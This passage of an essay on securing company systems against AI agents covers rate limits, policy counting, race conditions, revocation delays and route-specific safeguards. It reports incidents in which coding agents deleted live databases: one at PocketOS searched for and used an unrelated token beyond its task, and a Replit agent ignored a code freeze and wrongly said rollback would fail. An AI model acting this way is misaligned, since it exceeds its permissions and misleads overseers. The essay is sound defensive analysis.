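A limit on the number of requests may also fail to restrict how much each request returns. The Vienna team put 50,000 phone numbers in each query, so 3,700 queries could have covered 185 million numbers. The limit should therefore count phone numbers, customer records or dollars, depending on what the owner wants to protect.

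WhatsApp's repair follows this idea by estimating how many *different* accounts each user has looked up over the lifetime of their own account. A strict cap on queries would have interrupted normal use, because the app often looks up the same contacts again. A user who checks 300 friends every day stays at 300, while the count for someone who works through a country's phone numbers soon rises far higher. WhatsApp stores the estimate in a compact data structure, so it doesn't need to keep a list of the accounts each user looked up. Gegenhuber and colleagues report that WhatsApp also feeds these estimates to machine-learning models used to look for scrapers.

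With a cap on each account, anyone who can get more accounts can still make more lookups. Inside a company, the cap should also apply to the responsible principal, the person or team the 500 agents act for. If all the agents share one bucket, they get 3,700 requests an hour in total. This works only if every request records whom the agent is working for, even when another agent delegated the task to it.

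Some limits need to apply to the data, whoever asks for it. One employee's agent could ask for the average pay of ten people, and a colleague's agent for the average of nine of them. Neither answer reveals a salary, but anyone who sees both can work out the tenth person's. A shared limit on questions about the payroll table would cover this case. But one busy agent can use up the allowance and lock out everyone else, so the table's owner may prefer an alert to an automatic refusal.

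### Counting what a policy permits

An owner can look for these gaps before any agent runs by measuring how much a policy allows. A model counter, a program related to an SMT solver, calculates how many requests satisfy a formula, while an SMT solver looks for just one. In whole dollars, the rule "at most $500" allows 500 possible refunds on each order, or 5 million for a company with 10,000 orders. If every order cost $30, requiring that no refund exceed the price would reduce this to 300,000.

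In *Quantifying Permissiveness of Access Control Policies*, Eiers, Sankaran and colleagues (2022) present Quacky, a tool that counts the requests a cloud policy permits. In one of their examples, AWS changed the permissions of its own support systems in December 2021 and accidentally let them read the contents of customers' stored files. A bot published the change, and users spotted the mistake. In a simplified version of the policy, Quacky counted 2.22 × 10²⁰⁵ permitted requests with the mistake and 1.78 × 10²⁰⁵ without it. Removing a harmless action instead of the mistaken one left the count at 2.22 × 10²⁰⁵. Eiers and colleagues write that the mistake increased permissiveness "by almost an order of magnitude", but these figures show an increase of about 25 per cent.

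The numbers are so large because Quacky counts every possible file name up to a chosen length, unless the owner supplies a list of existing files. Most of the 10²⁰⁵ requests are for files that don't exist. The count also treats all requests alike, so permission to read one salary table adds less to the count than permission to read a thousand lunch menus. Counts are therefore better for comparing two versions of a policy than for judging one alone. In *Quacky* (2022), the same researchers ran the tool on 51 real policies from AWS, Microsoft and Google, and it took about 1 to 31 seconds on average, depending on the type of service.

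A count of real records is more informative alongside a rate limit. If a policy lets an agent read any of 4 million customer records and limits each agent to one a second, a single agent needs 46 days to copy them all. Five hundred agents need a little over two hours. The owner can judge whether anybody would notice in that time.

Later tools also suggest repairs. *Quantitative Policy Repair for Access Control on the Cloud* (Eiers, Sankaran and Bultan, 2023) starts from a maximum number of permitted requests and a list of requests that must stay possible, and tightens the policy until it meets both. *Automatically Reducing Privilege for Access Control Policies* takes the necessary requests from access logs, such as those of the past 90 days. This may remove permissions that people need only once a year. If agents have already used a gap during those 90 days, the tool will also treat those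 requests as necessary unless somebody reviews the log first.

A more basic limitation of counting is that it doesn't show how a principal behaves once the system is running. Quacky would give the same count for a clerk who opens 40 records a day and an agent that opens 40,000. *Evaluating Behavioral Context for Interpretable IAM Policy Risk Scoring in Cloud Environments* (2026) raises this limitation about analysis of policy documents in general.

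### Invariants on totals

An owner can state the unacceptable result as a limit on a total, such as "unapproved refunds on one order never exceed $500". Checking every possible series of refunds would take forever, but a solver can settle the matter by checking one step. Let *s* be the sum already refunded on the order without approval, and let *a* be the amount of the next refund. The solver looks for a case in which the total was acceptable before the request and isn't afterwards:

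(*s* ≤ 500) ∧ *Allow* ∧ (*s* + *a* > 500)

The current rule checks only *a* and the daily total, so the solver can return *s* = 500 and *a* = 500, which describes the second of the forty refunds. If the owner adds the condition *s* + *a* ≤ 500 to the rule, no such case exists. Each order's refund total starts at zero and no permitted refund can raise it above 500, so by induction the limit holds after any number of refunds. This proof assumes that the payment system always supplies the correct *s*, which may fail if several refunds run in parallel.

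The same check works for records read or messages sent. Inference is harder to cover, because what an agent can deduce depends on how the groups it asks about overlap. For this reason, Denning and Denning's *Data Security* treats inference controls separately from access controls.

### Replaying logs at a higher volume

An owner who doesn't know which totals matter can find out by experiment. The owner copies the permitted requests from an ordinary working day's log into a test system and runs them at ten, a hundred and a thousand times the recorded volume. At each level, the owner notes how many records left the system, how much money moved, and whether any limit or alarm responded. If a clerk's 40 record lookups become 40,000 and no limit or alarm responds, the owner has found a total that only the clerk's working speed was limiting.

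The replay has to vary the requests, or it will open the same 40 records a thousand times. It should also run once under a single credential and once under many, since a limit that stops one agent may not stop 500. The method can find a tracker only if the day's log already contains the queries that form it.

The Vienna study was in effect a test of this kind on a live service. The researchers first checked the US numbers from an old Facebook leak in less than an hour, then all 488 million numbers in the leak within a day. They went on to the rest of the world only because nothing had stopped them. An owner can run the same test with less risk by using invented customers and play money.

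### Scripts did this before agents

Attacks of this kind are not new and do not require an AI agent. Denning and colleagues published their attack in 1979. Gegenhuber and colleagues list enumeration attacks going back to 2010, when researchers tested 10.4 million email addresses on social networks, and their own study used ordinary programs, not AI agents. Any employee who could write a script could have copied the customer database or split a refund.

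This account of the mechanisms is correct, so owners can use existing defences. But the Vienna team needed expertise and a deliberate plan. They wrote a number generator, adapted a reverse-engineered client and worked out how Brazil and Mexico had changed their number formats. Inside a company, the people with access to refunds and customer records mostly couldn't write such programs, and those who could usually had no reason to. An agent has both the finance clerk's valid credentials and the ability to write a script. It may write one simply because a manager asked for a complete list, without anyone intending harm or even knowing that the script exists.

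This reply concerns how likely such events are, and there is still little evidence on that. The benchmarks of overeager agents record whether a run overstepped, so they don't measure how often agents read far more than a task requires. WhatsApp's history suggests that owners shouldn't wait for better figures. Researchers enumerated its accounts in 2012 and 2021, yet in 2025 five sessions on one server could still check more than 100 million phone numbers an hour.

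## Checks that fail when actions are fast or simultaneous

Like the proof about refund totals, the finance agent's daily limit of $10,000 can fail when several requests arrive together.

Suppose the agent has refunded $9,500 today, and a manager asks it to clear forty waiting refunds of $500 each. A clerk would submit them one after another. The first would bring the total to exactly $10,000, and the payment system would refuse the rest. The agent sends all forty at once to save time. For each request, the payment system follows these steps:

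1. Read today's total.
2. Refuse the refund if the total plus $500 is more than $10,000.
3. Pay the refund and record the new total.

If all forty requests finish step 1 before any of them reaches step 3, each one reads $9,500 and passes. The company pays out another $20,000, bringing the day's total to $29,500. The company's records may not show this, because each request calculates the new total as $9,500 + $500. All forty record $10,000, and the day appears to have ended exactly on the limit.

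Programmers call this a time-of-check to time-of-use fault. The condition was true when the system checked it but no longer true when the system acted. By the earlier definitions this is a software flaw, because the rule was right and the software applied it to an outdated number. But like many policy gaps, it stays hidden when only people use the system, because no clerk can submit forty forms within a few milliseconds.

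### Checking and updating in one step

The fix is to make the check and the update atomic, meaning that no other request can read or change the total between them. The payment system sends the database a single command that adds $500 to today's total only if the result is at most $10,000. The database applies such commands to the same record one at a time. The first raises the total to $10,000. The condition is then false for the other 39, so they change nothing and the system refuses those refunds. The system has to run this command before it pays, and subtract the $500 if the payment fails.

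A system can also lock the total while one request uses it, but it has to lock the right record. *Stateful Governance for Concurrent Agentic Systems* (2026) tested transfers that came from different accounts but counted towards one team's daily budget. Locking the accounts would not have helped, because no two transfers used the same one. In the larger test, 256 simultaneous transfers drew on a budget with room for 50. A simple check and a check with Cedar each let through about 80. The paper's own system, which coordinates every decision that depends on the same budget, let through exactly 50. A hand-written database transaction did too, so a company doesn't need a new product to fix this.

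### Gift cards spent more than once

Faults of this kind were common in web shops long before companies used agents. Warszawski and Bailis (2017), in *ACIDRain*, examined 12 popular programs for running online shops, which together supported more than two million websites. They used each shop normally, filling a basket and checking out, while the database logged every command. Their software then worked out which commands could interfere with each other if customers sent the same requests simultaneously. It needed only the log of one session in which nothing had gone wrong.

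The software flagged a median of 726 pairs of commands per shop, or 37 after the researchers narrowed the search to the data that mattered. They attacked their own test copies of the shops and confirmed 22 faults across 11 of the 12 programs. Nine corrupted the stock count, and eight let a customer spend a gift card more often than allowed. The other five let a customer add an item during checkout without paying for it, for example by paying for a pen and receiving a laptop as well.

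In 17 of the 22 cases, the programmers had not put the check and the update in one transaction, a set of commands that the database is supposed to treat as a unit. In the other five, they had used transactions, but these could still interfere with each other under the database's default settings. Putting the three refund steps in a transaction may therefore not remove the fault.

Warszawski and Bailis did not attack any live shop, and for eight of the faults they slowed the connection to the database by 200 milliseconds to make the collision easier to produce. But these faults do cause losses. In March 2014, an attacker sent thousands of simultaneous transfer requests to Flexcoin, a Bitcoin exchange, and overdrew one account after another until the exchange had lost all the coins it stored and had to close. Such faults can also do damage without an attacker. A user of Magento, one of the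 12 programs, described a sale that left a product's stock at minus 14.

Most shops never noticed the problem because they are not busy enough to trigger it. Warszawski and Bailis point out that even a few transactions a second can represent an enormous volume of sales. Some developers saw no problem. OpenCart's developers closed two of the reports, and Broadleaf's preferred to allow simultaneous use of a voucher so that checkouts would not fail. Later researchers have found more cases. Qiu, Shao and colleagues (2022) collected 157 races between requests in open-source web applications, and Cheng, Han and colleagues, in *Developer's Responsibility or Database's Responsibility?*, studied 93 concurrency bugs in database applications.

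### The time an agent spends thinking

An agent adds a longer gap of its own, because it spends seconds deciding what to do between reading something and acting on it. In *Mind the Gap*, Lilienthal and Hong (2025) studied this gap with 66 tasks from an existing set of simulated banking, travel, messaging and office work. They judged by hand that 56 were vulnerable, because an early step read something that a later step assumed hadn't changed.

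Researchers tried three defences on an agent running GPT-4o. Rewriting the user's prompt to discourage risky plans reduced the number of vulnerable plans from 55 to 53. A monitor that watched for risky pairs of tool calls caught 25 per cent of the vulnerable cases when the agent followed the reference steps, and 14 per cent when it made its own plans. The third defence fused two tool calls into one, which removed the agent's reasoning step between them. In the messaging tasks, this cut the average gap from 1.70 seconds to 0.07.

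With all three defences in place, the share of runs with a vulnerability fell from 12 to 8 per cent. If each task ran once, that is a drop from about eight tasks to five, which is too small to show much. The shorter gap between check and action is a more convincing result, but the fused tool still leaves a gap of 0.07 seconds. An outside change would have to be well timed to fall within it, but forty requests sent at once could still fit.

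In *Atomicity for Agents*, Jiang, Liu and colleagues (2026) found the same weakness in ten open-source browser agents. In one example, an agent decides to click on a spot on a news page, but an advertisement loads there while the agent is thinking, and it clicks the advertisement instead. In another, the price rises after the agent has checked it against the user's budget, and the agent confirms the purchase anyway. Their fix monitors the page while the agent plans and cancels the action if anything relevant has changed. This still leaves a gap of around a tenth of a second in which the page can change, because a browser cannot freeze a page.

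A company has more control over its own database. Zheng, Long and colleagues (2026) compared ways to use that control in *Stale Does Not Mean Unsafe*. They tested 16 operations, such as deleting a file or granting a role, and made another program change the data at the worst possible moment. Five of the eleven test situations (45.5 per cent) contained a dangerous change. When the software checked the data and then wrote to it in a separate step, the same share of trials ended in an unsafe change, so the check stopped none of them. A single command that tested the safety conditions as it wrote stopped all of them.

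That command checks only the conditions written into it. In another test, an approval expired just before the agent granted a role. The command required an approval but didn't check whether it had expired, so it granted the role in every trial. A cruder safeguard, which refuses to write if the record has changed in any way since the agent read it, blocked these grants. But it also blocked 80 per cent of the harmless changes, so agents working under it will often have to start again.

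The information an agent gets with a refusal can also affect whether it tries again. Zheng and colleagues tested this in cases where no retry was safe. Agents that were told only that the record had changed, and then got a possibly outdated copy of it, retried 48.2 per cent of the time. The rate was 1.6 per cent for agents that were told which condition had failed. The agents all ran on small models, so the rates may differ for the models that companies use, but a specific error message takes little work to add.

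Only two of the 39 papers in Rashidi's review address this problem in coding agents. He also describes a real case in which versions of Claude Code before 1.0.111 could run a project's code before the user had answered the prompt asking whether to trust the project.

### How much happens before a stop takes effect

People who supervise agents also act on outdated information, and their delays are longer. When an administrator revokes an agent's access, a service that stores its own copy of the policy keeps accepting the agent's requests until it fetches a new copy. A service that accepts login tokens without checking with the issuer keeps accepting the agent's token until it expires. Even a fast system leaves a small gap. Zheng and colleagues tested a design in which one system confirms the agent's authority and another makes the change. Whenever a revocation arrived between the two steps,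 the change still went through.

Alarms add to the delay. If an alarm counts each agent's record lookups once an hour, an agent that makes five lookups a second can open 18,000 records before the first count.

Approvals also go out of date. A manager approves a $2,000 refund on Monday, and the customer's bank reverses the original payment on Tuesday. The approval is still valid on Wednesday, so the agent issues the refund and the customer receives the money twice. A clerk who handled the case from start to finish might have remembered the bank's letter about the reversal. The payment system can prevent this if each approval covers one refund, expires soon, and is valid only while the order remains in the state the manager saw.

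If a group of agents takes at most *R* actions a second and a stop takes *D* seconds to work, then the number of actions before the stop is at most

*N* = *R* × *D*

The delay runs from the first harmful action until the last service refuses. Suppose the alarm takes ten minutes, a person needs three minutes to understand it, and the revocation takes two minutes to reach every service. With 200 agents at five actions a second, that allows

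200 × 5 × 900 = 900,000 actions

Two hundred clerks who each took one action a minute would take 3,000 actions in fifteen minutes. Fifteen minutes is a reasonable time to respond to a misbehaving clerk, and many incident procedures probably assume something similar.

The owner can also use the formula to calculate how quickly the stop has to work. To keep the damage below 1,000 actions at this rate, it has to work within one second, which rules out any procedure that includes a person. The owner then has to impose a rate limit or block harmful actions before they happen. The formula also assumes that the agents leave nothing running. If the finance agent has edited the nightly export job, the job will keep running under the payroll account after the agent loses its access.

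### Knight Capital

Some US brokers used to let customers send orders straight to an exchange under the broker's name, without checking the orders first. In 2010 the Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC) required such checks in Rule 15c3-5. To show the risk, its *Risk Management Controls for Brokers or Dealers With Market Access* (2010) gives the example of a faulty program that can place 1,000 orders a second. If the orders average 300 shares at $20 and nobody notices for two minutes, the program will have placed 120,000 orders worth $720 million.

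The rule therefore requires automated checks before an order reaches the market. These must block orders that would take a customer, or the broker as a whole, past a preset credit or capital limit. They must also block orders that look like mistakes because of their price or size, or because they repeat earlier ones. The broker must control the checks itself and review them at least once a year, and its chief executive must certify that they comply.

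Knight Capital, which handled about a tenth of all trading in listed US shares, had been subject to the rule for a year when its order system failed on 1 August 2012. According to the SEC's *In the Matter of Knight Capital Americas LLC* (2013), a technician had installed new software on seven of eight servers and missed the last one. That server still held a function that Knight had stopped using in 2003, and the new software reused the signal that switched that function on. The old function split a customer's order into smaller ones and originally stopped when it had filled the order. In 2005, Knight had moved the counter that made it stop, and had not tested the function since.

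When the market opened, 212 customer orders reached the eighth server, which kept sending smaller orders for each of them without end. In the 45 minutes it took to stop this, Knight made more than 4 million trades, or about 1,500 a second, and it eventually lost over $460 million.

Most of Knight's checks examined orders before they entered the router, the program that split them up, and nothing compared what left the router with what had gone in. The 212 orders were ordinary when Knight checked them. A company makes the same mistake if it checks the task it gives an agent but not the tool calls the agent makes to carry it out.

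Other controls could monitor trading but not stop it. Knight had set a $2 million limit on the account where the unwanted shares piled up, but exceeding it didn't block further orders. The main monitoring screen didn't display the limits or raise an alarm, and it fell behind when trading was heavy. Senior staff saw the position growing but couldn't quickly tell where it came from. An internal system had also sent staff 97 emails about the fault before the market opened, but nobody acted on them because Knight had not designed them as alerts.

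Staff made the problem worse when they tried to fix it. They suspected the new software and removed it from the seven servers where it was working correctly, which switched on the old function there too. Any improvised attempt to stop a system can make the problem worse, which is a reason to decide in advance how to disconnect it completely.

Knight had reviewed its controls and concluded that it complied with the rule. According to the SEC, the review mostly listed the existing controls and confirmed that they worked as intended, and Knight didn't consider what would happen if the router failed or whether the monitoring screen could block an order. Ten months before the failure, a different error had cost Knight nearly $7.5 million, and the company fixed that error without asking whether similar ones were possible elsewhere. Knight agreed to pay $12 million to settle the case, without admitting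 or denying the findings. It was the SEC's first enforcement action under the rule (SEC, 2013).

Brokers still make some of these mistakes. FINRA's *Market Access Rule*, guidance from the body that oversees US brokers, lists firms that set limits at unreasonable levels, and firms that rely on several separate controls without considering a customer's activity across all of them. The Knight case shows that a company can have a written limit, a screen and attentive staff, and still have no control that acts within the first minute. It is not evidence of how often agents misbehave, because Knight's router was faulty software with no goals.

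### Forcing the worst order of events

An owner can test for the forty-refund fault without waiting for it to happen by chance. Suppose two refund requests each read the total and later write it. These four steps can happen in six orders. In two of them, one request finishes before the other begins, and the limit holds. In the other four, both requests read the old total. The read and the write are usually so close together that the bad orders almost never occur, even on a busy system. When Zheng and colleagues forced the timing, the separate check stopped none of the dangerous changes. When they left the timing to chance, the same check let through at most 0.2 per cent unsafe changes, so an ordinary load test could easily miss the fault.

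The test should therefore force the bad order. The tester adds a pause after the read, holds each of the forty requests there until all have read the total, then releases them together. *Taking Time Out of TOCTOU* (2026) describes a tool that automates this for operating systems. The tester specifies the call to hold and the change to make, and the tool makes the change while the call is waiting.

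If the payment system locks the total properly, the second request cannot read it until the first has finished, so the forty requests will never all reach the pause. The test therefore needs a time limit, after which it lets the waiting request continue. Zheng and colleagues used a quarter of a second. Afterwards the tester should add up the money that left the account, because the recorded total may be $10,000 whether or not the system locked it properly.

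Testers can use log analysis like that in *ACIDRain* to choose which requests to test. The analysis took less than ten seconds per shop, whereas the researchers needed about two hours to reproduce each fault. But it covers only the requests in the log, so testers need to log a separate session for a rarely used operation. It also raises false alarms where the application has a lock that the database log doesn't show.

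### Timing a revocation and testing at full rate

An owner can also measure the delay *D*. In a revocation drill, a test agent sends one harmless, numbered request every second to each service it can use. An administrator is then told, without advance warning, to stop the agent, and the owner notes the last request that each service accepted. *D* is the time from that instruction to the last request accepted by any service. It includes the time spent finding the right person and the right screen, which may take longer than the revocation itself. Before the instruction is given, the test agent should also delegate a task to a second agent and schedule a job for later, so that the drill shows whether those stop too.

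A drill run under light load will give too low a figure if the controls slow down under heavy load, as Knight's monitoring screen did. The owner should repeat the drill during a load test at the whole group's rate, which is 1,000 actions a second for 200 agents at five each. FINRA advises brokers to check that their hard blocks trigger when an order crosses a limit. The owner can do the same by including some refunds that the payment system should refuse.

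The owner also has to make sure that no test data stays in use afterwards. Knight's $7.5 million loss began with a weekend recovery test. One trading desk was still using the test data when the market opened on Monday.

The load test should also include a check that responds too slowly. If the service that supplies the daily total doesn't respond in time, the payment system has to either refuse the refund or pay it without checking the total. Programmers sometimes choose to pay it so that a brief fault won't hold up customers. That might let through one or two extra refunds when a few clerks use the system, but 200 agents can overload the service with their own requests, so the daily limit is no longer enforced just when they are sending the most refunds.

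## Safeguards that exist only on the route people take

Suppose the company's refund form asks the clerk to confirm the customer's name and the amount, then holds the payment until the next morning so that somebody can still cancel it. The finance agent doesn't use the form. It sends refunds through the payment system's application programming interface (API), which accepts requests directly from programs and pays at once. The policy permits the refund on both routes, so a solver would find no difference between them. But the company's programmers built the confirmation and the overnight delay into the form, so neither applies to refunds sent through the API.

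Second signatures and unwritten rules can fail in the same way. The office software may require a manager's signature when the payment system does not. An unwritten rule, such as leaving the live system alone on Fridays, restrains only people who know it. Programmers have good reason to leave confirmation questions out of an API, since most programs that use it have nobody to answer them.

### PocketOS and Railway

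PocketOS makes booking software for car rental firms and kept its live database with Railway, a hosting company. *An AI Agent Just Destroyed Our Production Data. It Confessed in Writing*, by the company's founder, Crane, describes an incident on 24 April 2026, when a coding agent (Cursor, running Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.6) was working on the staging environment, a separate version of the system for testing. The agent ran into a credential that didn't match, set out to fix the problem by deleting a storage volume, and searched for a token that would let it. It found one in an unrelated file. Crane had created that token to add and remove web domains and didn't know it could also delete volumes. The agent used it to delete the volume that held the live database with a single API request, which Crane says took nine seconds.

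Railway's dashboard, the website where people manage their projects, would have delayed the same deletion for 48 hours, during which the user could have cancelled it. Railway's Abdelwahab confirms in *Your AI wants to nuke your database. Guardrails fix that* that the API had no such delay. He explains that deployment scripts rely on the API to carry out a command as soon as it has authenticated the sender.

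Crane wrote that every Railway token had full power over an account, but according to Abdelwahab, Railway already offered narrower ones. He said the page for creating tokens didn't make the choice obvious, and this token had the broadest access available. In both versions, someone who wanted to manage domains got a token that could delete a database. Crane wrote about 30 hours after the deletion, when he had restored a three-month-old copy and believed the backups were gone too. Railway later recovered the data, as Tom's Hardware also reported.

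Railway then changed the API so that volume deletions wait 48 hours there too, as announced in its *Changelog #0288* (2026). It also delayed the deletion of backups and said it would reconsider how users create tokens. The waiting period is a good safeguard to extend to programs because nobody has to answer a confirmation prompt, so existing scripts keep working. But it helps only if somebody notices the deletion within 48 hours, and it covers only the volume. If an agent emptied the tables inside the database, the volume would still be there and there would be no deletion to cancel.

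A written instruction was also too narrow. When Crane asked the agent to explain its actions, it quoted a rule against destructive git commands (those that alter the stored history of a program's code) unless the user asks for them. An agent's later explanation is poor evidence of why it acted, but the rule as quoted mentions only git, and the agent deleted the volume through a hosting API.

A safer route to the database protects it only if the agent can't reach the less safe one. Abdelwahab recommends that agents use a newer connection to Railway, which has short-lived tokens and a fixed list of tools, and he writes that an agent can't "go rogue" there. That may be true of the newer connection, but the PocketOS agent found a token and used the old API without being told to.

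### A code freeze at Replit

In July 2025, Jason Lemkin, the founder of SaaStr, was building an app with Replit's coding agent. He had declared a code freeze, an instruction to leave the program unchanged. During the freeze, the agent deleted his live database, according to posts quoted by The Stack. In a post reproduced by NDTV, Replit's chief executive, Amjad Masad, confirmed that an agent "in development" had deleted production data and called this unacceptable.

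The agent's development session had permission to change the live database, and the freeze did not remove that permission. Among programmers, a freeze can work by custom, because everyone on the team knows what it means and would have to explain breaking it. Here the freeze was only an instruction in a conversation. SaaStr pointed out that users also had no planning mode in which they could discuss changes without letting the agent make any.

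Lemkin nearly missed the remaining safeguard, the ability to restore the data. Fortune (2025) reported that the agent told him a rollback would not work, but he recovered the data manually. According to SaaStr, the agent said this because it had no access to Replit's internal documentation on backups. A person who learns about the system only through the agent may therefore give up on data that could be recovered.

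Replit announced a planning mode, better rollback and separate databases for development and live use. The separation was in beta when Digital Watch's *Replit revamps data architecture following live database deletion* described it. According to Replit's current documentation, the agent's sessions connect to the development database and the published app uses the live one. This separation is a stronger safeguard than a freeze because it works even when the agent ignores an instruction. However, an agent that found a credential for the live database in a file could still get around it.

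### Two signatures at Amazon

Amazon and the press disagree about an AWS failure in December 2025. Unnamed employees told the Financial Times that Kiro, Amazon's coding agent, chose to "delete and recreate the environment" it was working on, according to The Verge's *Amazon blames human employees for an AI coding agent’s mistake*. This reportedly interrupted one service in parts of mainland China for 13 hours. Kiro normally needs two people to approve its changes, but it had its operator's permissions, which a human error had made broader than expected.

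Amazon denies that AI was to blame. It attributes the interruption to a misconfigured role and argues that any developer tool, or a person working by hand, could have caused the same problem. The failure affected only Cost Explorer, which shows customers their spending, in one of 39 regions, and no customer asked about it. Amazon also denies the Financial Times's report of a second AWS outage. Amazon's statement doesn't give the length of the interruption, but a spokesperson quoted in CRN's *AWS Outage Was ‘Not AI’ Caused Via Kiro Coding Tool, Amazon Confirms* called it brief.

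In both accounts, a role had more access than anyone intended. If the employees are right about the two signatures, Kiro's usual process for changes required them, but the operator's role allowed changes without them. Amazon has since made peer review mandatory for access to production systems, so the requirement no longer depends on which tool is used. Amazon is right that the role was too broad whether or not an agent used it, but a person with that role might well have asked a colleague before deleting a whole environment.

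### Why an approval doesn't transfer

An employer who gives an engineer access to the live system has usually considered that engineer's experience and the work they will do. If the engineer then runs an agent under the same role, the agent gets the same access, but nobody has considered whether it should. Similarly, Crane had agreed to let the holder of the PocketOS token manage domains, but Railway's API also accepted the token as authority to delete a volume.

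A company could add the refund form's question to the API, but an agent can answer a question as easily as it can send a request. Some agents already use the same pages as people, clicking buttons in a browser. *Identity Management for Agentic AI*, written for the OpenID Foundation, warns that these agents bypass API controls and that a website can hardly tell their clicks from the user's. A "type DELETE to confirm" box protects people from an absent-minded click, but a browser agent can type the word.

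Crane therefore wants confirmations that an agent cannot complete, such as a text message or an email. The OpenID paper describes a standard for this, in which the agent pauses while the system sends the user an approval request on a trusted device. The device matters because many assistants can read their user's email, and an agent with that access could open the confirmation message and follow the link.

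### Too many questions

People can't answer every question that agents might raise. At 15 seconds each, 2,000 requests a day would take one person more than eight hours. The OpenID paper expects users to have dozens of agents that make thousands of decisions daily. To limit consent fatigue, it suggests three ways to ask less often:

- An administrator sets limits in advance, for example on spending.
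- The user approves a goal, and software translates it into narrow permissions.
- The system asks only about unusual or risky requests.

The paper argues for these from examples and doesn't test them. A user study from August, *Do User-Authored Permission Policies Improve Protection Against AI Agent Overreach?* (Yan, 2026), gives some evidence about similar designs. Yan recruited US residents from outside the software industry to supervise a simulated assistant through one scripted day. The user's tasks required 11 of the day's 18 actions. The other seven went beyond those tasks and included buying a $25 airport lounge pass, reading bank transactions and permanently deleting an old timesheet.

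One group approved or refused every action. For a second group, a language model had reviewed the actions beforehand, allowing eight and referring ten to the participant. The third group wrote standing rules before the day began, choosing "allow", "ask" or "never" for spending money, sending or publishing information, deleting things and reading private information. Yan treated such rules as a design that still needed testing.

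| | Approved each action | Model reviewed first | Wrote rules first |
|---|---|---|---|
| Participants | 34 | 44 | 35 |
| Unrequested actions blocked | 59.6% | 53.9% | 39.6% |
| Average number of prompts | 18.0 | 10.0 | 10.9 |
| Average time, including writing rules | 142 s | 120 s | 129 s |

The group with rules blocked the least. After adjustment for differences between actions, its blocking rate was 20.1 percentage points below that of the group that approved everything (95 per cent confidence interval 8.1 to 32.1). It was also 14.5 points below that of the model-review group, but this difference was no longer statistically reliable after Yan corrected for the number of comparisons.

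Participants chose "ask" for 114 of their 140 rules, which left those decisions until a prompt appeared. Of the 148 unrequested actions that went ahead in this group, participants approved 133 at the prompt, and 15 ran under an "allow" rule. Participants had reason to avoid "never", since those rules also blocked 11 actions that the tasks required. For private information, 23 of the 35 participants chose "ask", but they could not have known when they wrote the rule that "never" would have blocked every unrequested action and no required one.

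It is unclear from Yan's data why this group approved so much. Participants agreed to 66.8 per cent of the unrequested actions they were asked about, compared with 40.3 per cent in the group asked to approve every action. This could be partly because "never" rules had already removed the actions people objected to most. But that can't explain why more unrequested actions went ahead overall, even counting the actions that "never" rules blocked.

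The reviewing model referred all seven unrequested actions to the participants, so better detection would not have helped. The participants still approved 46.1 per cent of these actions. Fatigue is unlikely to explain the whole problem, since even the group with the most prompts answered only 18, spending about eight seconds on each. People in all three groups said they felt in control.

Yan counted an action as unrequested if the task didn't call for it, even if the participant welcomed it. At least 84 per cent of participants in every group agreed to a call to the airport to confirm the flight, and such a call isn't a policy gap if the user wants it. But in the group with rules, participants also approved 24 of the 56 prompts about unrequested actions that the same participant had earlier said the assistant should never take.

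The study has a single author, and participants risked no money or data of their own. Yan also added people to the rule-writing group after random assignment had ended. The result was similar without them, but that left only 16 people in the group. The four categories were broad, and more people might have decided in advance if the rules had been narrower, such as a spending limit for each shop. The study is still a reason to doubt that an owner can fix a missing safeguard by adding a prompt.

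### When both signatures come from agents

A company without enough staff time to review requests may let one agent approve another's. Gekker and colleagues advise against relying on this. Two agents share blind spots, and one malicious input may fool both, whereas two people bring different knowledge of the case.

The effect of shared mistakes is easy to calculate. Let *p* be the chance that a reviewer misses a bad request, and let *ρ* measure how closely two reviewers' mistakes go together, from 0 for unrelated to 1 for identical. The chance that both miss the request is

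*p*² + *ρp*(1 − *p*)

If two people each miss 10 per cent of cases and their mistakes are unrelated, 1 per cent of cases get past both. If two agents each miss only 5 per cent but the correlation between their mistakes, *ρ*, is 0.5, then 0.25 + 0.5 × 4.75 ≈ 2.6 per cent get past both. The pair of agents therefore misses more than the pair of people, even though each agent alone misses half as many cases as each person.

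These numbers are invented, and people's mistakes are related too. Two clerks with the same impatient manager may both approve a refund without checking it properly. Gekker and colleagues argue their point without measuring it, and they disclose that some of them work for companies that sell AI security services. An agent reviewer also doesn't tire, and in Yan's study a model identified every unrequested action. An agent is therefore useful as an extra check, or for choosing what people should review, but it doesn't replace the second person.

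The system also has to know whom each agent works for. If one of a clerk's agents requests a refund and another approves it, the record shows two signatures from one person. When a rule requires two people, the system should check whose agents made the request and the approval, and refuse the refund if both belong to the same person.

### Comparing the routes

An owner can find missing safeguards by trying the same action on every route:

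1. List the actions that would be costly or hard to reverse, such as paying money, deleting records, publishing information and changing access rights.
2. For each action, list every route to it, including forms, APIs, command-line tools, bulk uploads, scheduled jobs and direct connections to the database.
3. Write down the safeguards that each route is supposed to have.
4. In a test copy of the system, try the action on every route as the same principal. Record what stopped it, whom the system asked and whether the action could be undone.
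5. Compare the results for each action.

It is important to use the same principal throughout. If a manager tests the form and the finance agent tests the API, a difference in the results may come from their permissions instead of the route. In the example below, the finance agent made every attempt in a test copy of the company's systems:

| Action | Route | Expected safeguards | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
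| Refund $900 | Refund form | manager approves; payment waits overnight | as expected |
| | Payment API | manager approves; payment waits overnight | manager approved; paid at once |
| | Bulk upload | manager approves; payment waits overnight | paid at once without approval |
| Change a supplier's bank details | Supplier form | second clerk approves; three-day wait | as expected |
| | Supplier API | second clerk approves; three-day wait | changed at once |
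| Delete old invoices | Archive screen | retype folder name; 30 days to undo | as expected |
| | Token in a settings file | none, because nobody had listed this route | deleted at once, with no undo |

An agent can choose its route, so an action is only as well protected as its weakest one. If *S*(*r*) is the set of safeguards that the test found on route *r*, the safeguards that the agent can't avoid are those common to all the routes it can reach:

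*S*(*r*₁) ∩ *S*(*r*₂) ∩ *S*(*r*₃) ∩ …

A refund made through the form requires approval and an overnight wait. A refund through the API requires only approval, and one made by bulk upload requires neither. Neither safeguard covers all three routes, so neither is certain to apply. If the company required approval for bulk uploads, approval would become unavoidable, but refunds made through the API or by bulk upload would still skip the overnight wait.

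Before the PocketOS incident, Railway would have needed two rows in this table, because users had 48 hours to undo a volume deletion made on the dashboard but no time to undo one made through the API. Railway's written policy wouldn't have shown this difference, because the user had permission to delete the volume by either route.

The tester should repeat the attempts with every credential the agent could find on its machine, since agents occasionally use one that belongs to somebody else. The tester should also try to undo the action and to cut the wait short. If the agent can restore a deleted volume but can also empty the bin that holds it, the 48-hour wait offers little protection against that agent.

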